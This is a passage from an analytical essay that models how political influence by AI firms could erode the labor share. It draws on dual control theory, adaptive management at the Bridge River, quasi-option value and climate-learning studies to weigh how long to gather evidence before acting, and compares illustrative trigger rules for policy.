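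| Fuller lobbying disclosure | A better estimate of $m$, and its separation from $k$ | Low | A change in federal law |
| Employer reports | A rough count of jobs lost to AI | Medium, mostly for employers | Employers decide what counts as AI-related |

Before running the full experiment on any of these, a modeler can run two smaller tests used at NASA and described by Zeng and colleagues. The first checks whether a measurement contains any information about the quantity of interest. It is doubtful that layoff counts contain information about $k$, because a company may replace workers with AI whether or not anyone has lobbied. The second checks whether the readings are frequent and widespread enough. New York's reports alone would fail this test, because a comparison across regions needs the same questions in other states.

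The errors of a new indicator are unknown until it exists, so Zeng and colleagues suggest running the experiment with both best-case and worst-case assumptions about them. If the regional noise variance were 1.28 instead of 0.64, ten independent regions would need 77 quarters instead of 39. That is still fewer quarters than the present national figure would need, but more than a national figure with half the observation error would.

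## Deciding when to act before the coupling strengths are known

Better indicators would shorten the wait for a usable estimate of $k$, but the effect of political pull on wages is easiest to measure once it has become large. If pull stays at 2, an analyst needs 96 quarters to estimate $k$ to within 0.02. Suppose instead that something outside the loop, such as an investment boom, raises pull by 10% a quarter. The information in each reading grows with the square of pull, so $n$ quarters add

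$$25\left(1 + 1.21 + \dots + 1.21^{\,n-1}\right) = 25 \times \frac{1.21^{\,n} - 1}{0.21}$$

units of precision. Reaching the required 2,400 takes only about 16 quarters, but pull is then 9.2, more than four times its starting value. If $k$ is 0.14 and the labor share starts at its baseline, the total loss by then is 6.2 points, compared with 2.3 points under steady pull. More than half of the information arrives in the last four quarters.

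A government that acts early, by contrast, makes $k$ harder to estimate. If it halves a steady pull, the estimate takes four times as long. Critics could say that the danger had never existed, and answering them would take decades of data.

### Actions that also provide information

Feldbaum introduced dual control, in which an action both steers a system and reveals how it works, in *Dual control theory. I* (1960). *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains that ordinary adaptive control uses only past observations, whereas dual control also takes future ones into account. A dual controller may therefore choose an action that performs worse now because the result will improve later decisions.

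In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) worked through an example with two decisions. A controller has to keep a quantity near zero while a constant force pushes it upward. The controller can push back, but the strength of its push is unknown. In one case the best estimate of that strength was zero, so even the direction in which a push would move the quantity was unknown. A controller that relied on this estimate did nothing, so it gained no information about the effect of a push, and its average loss was 24.1. The best first move was a moderate push, which showed the direction in time for the second decision and lowered the average loss to 17.6.

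Experimenting was less useful in their other six cases. In five, the best first push was smaller than one based only on the best guess, because when a push's effect is uncertain, pushing harder makes the outcome more uncertain. In all six, a simple rule that allowed for uncertainty but did not include planning for learning did slightly better than the algorithm Bar-Shalom and Tse designed for experimenting.

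They also note that the exact solution can be computed for only a few problems, because the computation grows too quickly with the number of unknowns. Researchers still publish solutions for special cases, such as the single-input systems in *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026). A model with six unknown couplings would need approximations.

The total cost of learning by experiment depends partly on what the experiment varies. *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) compared experiments aimed at particular parameters with random variation of the controls. The targeted experiments had the lowest total cost. Random variation led to slightly lower costs after the experiment, but the reduction was too small to offset the cost of the experiment itself.

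The most informative experiment on AI firms' political influence would be to raise it, but that is the harm the government wants to avoid. Lowering it is the acceptable alternative, and is also informative if the change is large and lasts long enough to show up in the labor share.

### Adaptive management and the Bridge River

Ecologists have tried to put a similar idea into practice through adaptive management. According to Rist and colleagues, in *Adaptive management*, C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed the approach in the 1970s, partly out of frustration with attempts to predict ecosystems by modeling. In the passive form, managers follow the policy that currently looks best and update their model as monitoring data come in. In the active form, they vary the policy on purpose. Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, describes such policies as experiments that probe how an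 ecosystem responds as people change their behavior in it.

*Adaptive Management of Flows in a Regulated River* (Bradford, Korman and Sneep, 2022) describes one of the few long experiments that managers completed. A dam in British Columbia had left more than 3 kilometers of the Bridge River dry. In the 1990s, regulators and the dam's operator agreed to release some water, but didn't know how much would be best for young salmon and trout. More water might create more habitat and therefore more fish, or the stronger flow might damage more habitat than it added. Experts leaned toward the second hypothesis, but were uncertain enough to justify an experiment.

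The plan was a series of four-year trials with average releases of 0, 3, 1 and 6 cubic meters per second, but the release of 3 lasted 11 years and the release of 1 never took place. In 2016, problems with the dam's equipment forced the operator to release about 20 cubic meters per second for three years, and the researchers turned this into another trial. After 26 years, the total mass of young fish was highest at the lowest release and fell as the flow increased, as the experts had predicted.

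The result is useful for managing the river, but the design had weaknesses that would also affect a test of AI policy. There was only one river, so anything else that changed between trials could look like an effect of the flow. Returning to a release of 6 after 2018 provided a partial check on this. The managers also changed the seasonal pattern of later releases to protect Chinook salmon, which had declined after the first release. That was sensible, but it made the trials harder to compare.

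### Why most programs never reached the experiment

In *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, Walters (1997) reviewed 25 planning exercises he had taken part in over 20 years. Only seven led to large experiments, and he thought only two of those had adequate controls and replication. A decade later, in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, Walters (2007) counted more than 100 attempts at adaptive management by various groups, most of which never began an experimental program. He blamed a lack of monitoring funds, decision makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of leading a program.

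His earlier paper describes the obstacles in more detail. In seven of the 25 cases, agencies kept building more elaborate models instead of running the experiment. Opponents called experiments too expensive or too risky for rare species. Agencies feared that admitting uncertainty would damage their credibility, and conservationists disagreed among themselves about which species to favor. People who build a filter for AI's effects could face the first obstacle too, if improving the filter becomes a reason to postpone decisions.

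Walters gives the Columbia River as an example of a missed opportunity. Dam operators there raised spring flows to help young salmon reach the sea, at a cost of more than $40 million a year in lost electricity. Because they raised the flows every year, nobody could separate the effect of the flows from the effects of other changes in the river and the ocean. Alternating high and normal flows in two-year blocks would have cost less, and people would have learned more about whether the higher flows worked.

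In the two-variable model, the length of such blocks strongly affects how precisely $k$ can be estimated. Suppose that pull would otherwise stay at 2, that the noise variance is 0.16, and that an unknown constant cause also lowers the labor share. The government suspends AI firms' lobbying every other year. If pull dropped to zero and returned immediately, ten years of data would give $k$ with a standard error of 0.063. But pull in the model fades by only a fifth each quarter and recovers as slowly, which raises the standard error to 0.24, too large to be useful. A single suspension covering the last five years of the decade would reduce it to 0.073, but, as at the Bridge River, any other change that began at the same time would look like an effect of the suspension.

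### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a related choice, in which a society can develop a wilderness now or keep it and learn more about its value. Development is irreversible, so keeping the wilderness has an additional benefit called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Claude Henry published a similar analysis, also in 1974.

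With gradual disempowerment, the irreversible step could happen while the government waits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy costs 2 and would prevent an irreversible loss of 20, and that the danger is real with probability 0.2. Waiting reveals the truth, but if the danger is real, the loss locks in first with probability $q$. The expected cost of waiting is

$$0.2\,\bigl[\,20q + 2(1-q)\,\bigr] = 0.4 + 3.6\,q$$

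Acting now brings a loss of 2. Waiting for the information avoids that loss in the 80% of cases without danger, which is worth 1.6, but the risk of lock-in reduces this gain by $3.6q$. Waiting is therefore better only if $q$ is below 0.44.

The limit on $q$ applies to the whole wait, so the chance of lock-in each quarter has to stay below about 3.6% if learning takes 16 quarters and below 0.6% if it takes 96. Faster growth in pull would shorten the wait but probably also make lock-in more likely.

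If the government can recover half the cost of the policy when the danger turns out to be absent, acting now costs

$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$$

on average, and waiting is better only if $q$ is below 0.22. This is an argument for policies that are cheap to undo, such as a temporary limit on lobbying instead of a new agency with its own buildings and staff.

Walters recommends looking for reversible alternatives to irreversible measures. Environmental groups wanted power plants on the Hudson River to stop killing fish larvae by installing cooling towers, which could cost as much as $1 billion. The reversible alternative was to schedule nuclear plant refueling so that larval deaths rose and fell in a two-year cycle. That would cost several million dollars a year and show how much the deaths affected the fish population.

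Policies can themselves be irreversible. The OECD points out that a policy may require equipment that has no other use, and that the money spent on it can't be recovered. The same reasoning can therefore favor delaying a policy. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares quasi-option value with the theory of business investment, in which a firm may do better to postpone spending it can't recover.

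A policy can also prevent the government from learning whether to keep it. If a ban reduced pull to zero, labor share figures would contain no further information about $k$. Even if the danger were absent, the government would not find out, so it would have no reason to repeal the ban and recover half the cost. Acting now would again cost 2. *Solar Geoengineering, Learning, and Experimentation* (Kelly, Heutel and colleagues, 2021) models a similar problem, in which artificially cooling the planet would change what people could learn about how sensitive temperatures are to carbon and how well the cooling works.

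### How long climate policymakers might have to wait

Climate economists have estimated how long such learning takes, beginning with *Bayesian learning, growth, and pollution* (Kelly and Kolstad, 1999). In that paper's model, a planner sets emissions policy without knowing how much heat the ocean absorbs. Each year the planner updates its estimate of this amount from global temperature, but random weather obscures the signal, and learning takes about 90 years. Leach (2007) studied uncertainty about climate sensitivity and found that learning could take thousands of years when two parameters of the temperature equation were unknown.

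Kelly and Tan (2013), in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, modeled a planner who doesn't know the strength of climate feedbacks, and found that ruling out the worst values can take much less time than learning the true one. When feedbacks are strong, small differences in their strength make large differences in eventual warming. The planner's best estimate is 2.76°C of warming for a doubling of greenhouse gases, with a long tail of much higher values. Narrowing the estimate to within 5% of the truth took 50 to 100 years. But if the true value was moderate, the planner could rule out warming above 4.26°C with 99% confidence in less than a decade, because ordinary temperatures are evidence against extreme sensitivity. Ruling out the tail took longer if the true value was high.

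The distinction also matters for $k$. The table shows how long it would take, with average data, for the probability that the loop is past its runaway threshold of 0.2 to fall below 1%. The calculation uses a pull of 2, a noise variance of 0.16 and the usual prior.

| True $k$ | Quarters needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 18 |
| 0.14 | 51 |
| 0.19 | About 2,100 |

A society far from the threshold could reassure itself in two years. One just below it could never do so in practice.

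In Kelly and Tan's model, the prospect of learning reduced the best amount of early action but did not eliminate it. Without learning, the best policy cut current emissions 38% below the level that would be right if the sensitivity were certain, compared with 19% with learning. They also report a 2004 study by Keller, Bolker and Bradford, which found that when learning is slow and a climate threshold is uncertain, substantial early cuts are justified to avoid crossing the threshold by accident.

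These estimates all assume that the planner's equations are correct. Kelly and Tan's model has one temperature equation with one unknown parameter. In reality, published ranges for climate sensitivity hardly narrowed between the late 1970s and the early 2010s, despite several more decades of temperature data. The equations in a model of AI's effects are less well established, so it would probably overstate the speed of learning even more.

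### Comparing rules for acting

If the government must act now or never, it should act whenever the probability of danger exceeds $2/20 = 10\%$. Under the usual prior for $k$, the probability of a runaway loop is already 16%, so by this rule the government would act before the first reading. Waiting makes sense only if the data are likely to change the decision.

Suppose the true $k is either 0.14, which is safe, or 0.25, which is dangerous and has probability 0.2. The government reviews the filter's estimate once, after 20 quarters with pull at 2. If $k$ is 0.25, there is a 20% chance that the loss has locked in by then. The costs are the same as before. The table compares several rules by expected cost, including the cost of justified action.

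| Rule | False alarms | Missed or late alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 1.60 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Act if the probability exceeds 10% at the review | 0.56 | 0.86 | 1.73 |
| Act if it exceeds 20% | 0.31 | 0.98 | 1.59 |
| Act if it exceeds 50% | 0.06 | 1.60 | 1.90 |
| Act now in half the country, and in the rest if it exceeds 20% | 0.95 | 0.49 | 1.80 |
| Never act | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

**Probability triggers.** The 20% trigger has the lowest expected loss. It would lead to unnecessary action 19% of the time if $k$ were 0.14, and would miss the danger 6% of the time if $k$ were 0.25. Lock-in before the review accounts for 0.80 of its 0.98 expected loss from missed or late alarms, and no choice of trigger can reduce that part. If the chance of lock-in before the review were above 32% instead of 20%, acting now would have a lower expected loss. That limit is lower than the earlier 44% because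 five years of data leave some uncertainty about $k$. Checking the estimate every quarter would catch some dangers sooner but create more chances for a false alarm.

**Robust rules.** A government may not trust any single model enough to use its probabilities. In an earlier section, four rival explanations of the labor share fitted equally well, but only one had $k$ above the threshold. A rule that acts if any model has $k$ above the threshold would act immediately and incur the loss of 1.60 from false alarms shown in the first row. A rule that waits until all four do would never act, because one has $k = 0$, and would incur the loss of 4.00 from missed alarms shown in the last row.

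A compromise is to choose the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the extra loss compared with what would have been best in hindsight. Acting now has a regret of at most 2, which occurs if the danger turns out to be absent. If the danger is real, the 20% trigger leads to an average loss of 6.4, which is 4.4 more than acting at once, so this approach also favors acting now. However, it ignores how likely the danger is, and would give the same answer if the probability were 1% instead of 20%.

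Control engineers have studied systems that choose among several models as evidence arrives. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) warns that switching can cause instability even when every option is stable by itself. A government that repeatedly passed and repealed a limit on lobbying might have a similar problem, as companies adjusted to each change. It could switch less often by passing the limit above 20% but repealing it only below, say, 5%.

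**Staggered policies.** Acting first in half the states leads to a higher total loss than the 20% trigger in this example, but it halves the loss from missed or late alarms. The table assumes that staggering doesn't improve the estimate. If comparing the two groups revealed the truth by the time of the review, the total would fall from 1.80 to 1.56, slightly below the trigger's. *Adaptive Management: From More Talk to Real Action* distinguishes systems where managers can try different treatments at the same time from those where they have to try one after another. States can try different labor laws at the same time, but federal lobbying rules have to be tried one after another. Staggering would therefore give little protection if lock-in happened through the federal government, because firms could keep their influence in Washington while half the states restricted it.

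Applying a weak measure nationwide is riskier than applying a full-strength one in half the country. Walters expected that modest releases from a dam might harm a trout fishery yet be too small for endangered sturgeon to spawn. Similarly, with $k = 0.25$ and $m = 0.1$, a law that reduced $m$ by a tenth would leave $km$ at 0.0225, still above the 0.02 at which the loop runs away, so society would bear the burden of the law and still lose control.

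### Delay and manipulation

The main political objection to triggers is that they give officials a respectable reason to wait. Walters argues that inaction is often the rational choice for them. Acting brings immediate complaints from affected industries and a risk of embarrassment, while even a short delay may leave the decision to a successor. Even after a trigger has gone off, an official can ask for another year of data. If pull grows by 10% a quarter, it more than doubles over a two-year delay.

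A legislature could counter this by passing the policy in advance, so that it takes effect automatically unless lawmakers vote to stop it. But someone still has to collect the data. In a later comment, *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, Walters describes a California law that required an adaptive approach to evaluating marine protected areas. Many groups helped choose the areas, but few were interested in monitoring whether the areas worked.

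Technical choices can determine whether a trigger goes off. After decades of data, an estimate of 0.14 could still set off a 10% trigger if the filter lets $k$ drift, but not if it treats $k$ as constant. The law would have to fix the prior, the drift rate and the data vintage in advance, or whoever ran the filter would in effect make the decision. But then the analyst could not correct a mistake in the model without appearing to move the trigger.

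Companies could also influence the result by misreporting their lobbying. Hiding it makes $k$ look too large if the filter holds $m$ fixed, which could set off the trigger. Firms that wanted to avoid the trigger would do better to overreport, for example by counting ordinary marketing as lobbying. If the true $k$ were 0.25 and recorded pull were twice the real figure, the estimate would be about 0.125, well below the threshold. A trigger based on the product $km$ would resist both kinds of misreporting, because it needs only the labor share, but it would not show which of the two couplings to act on.
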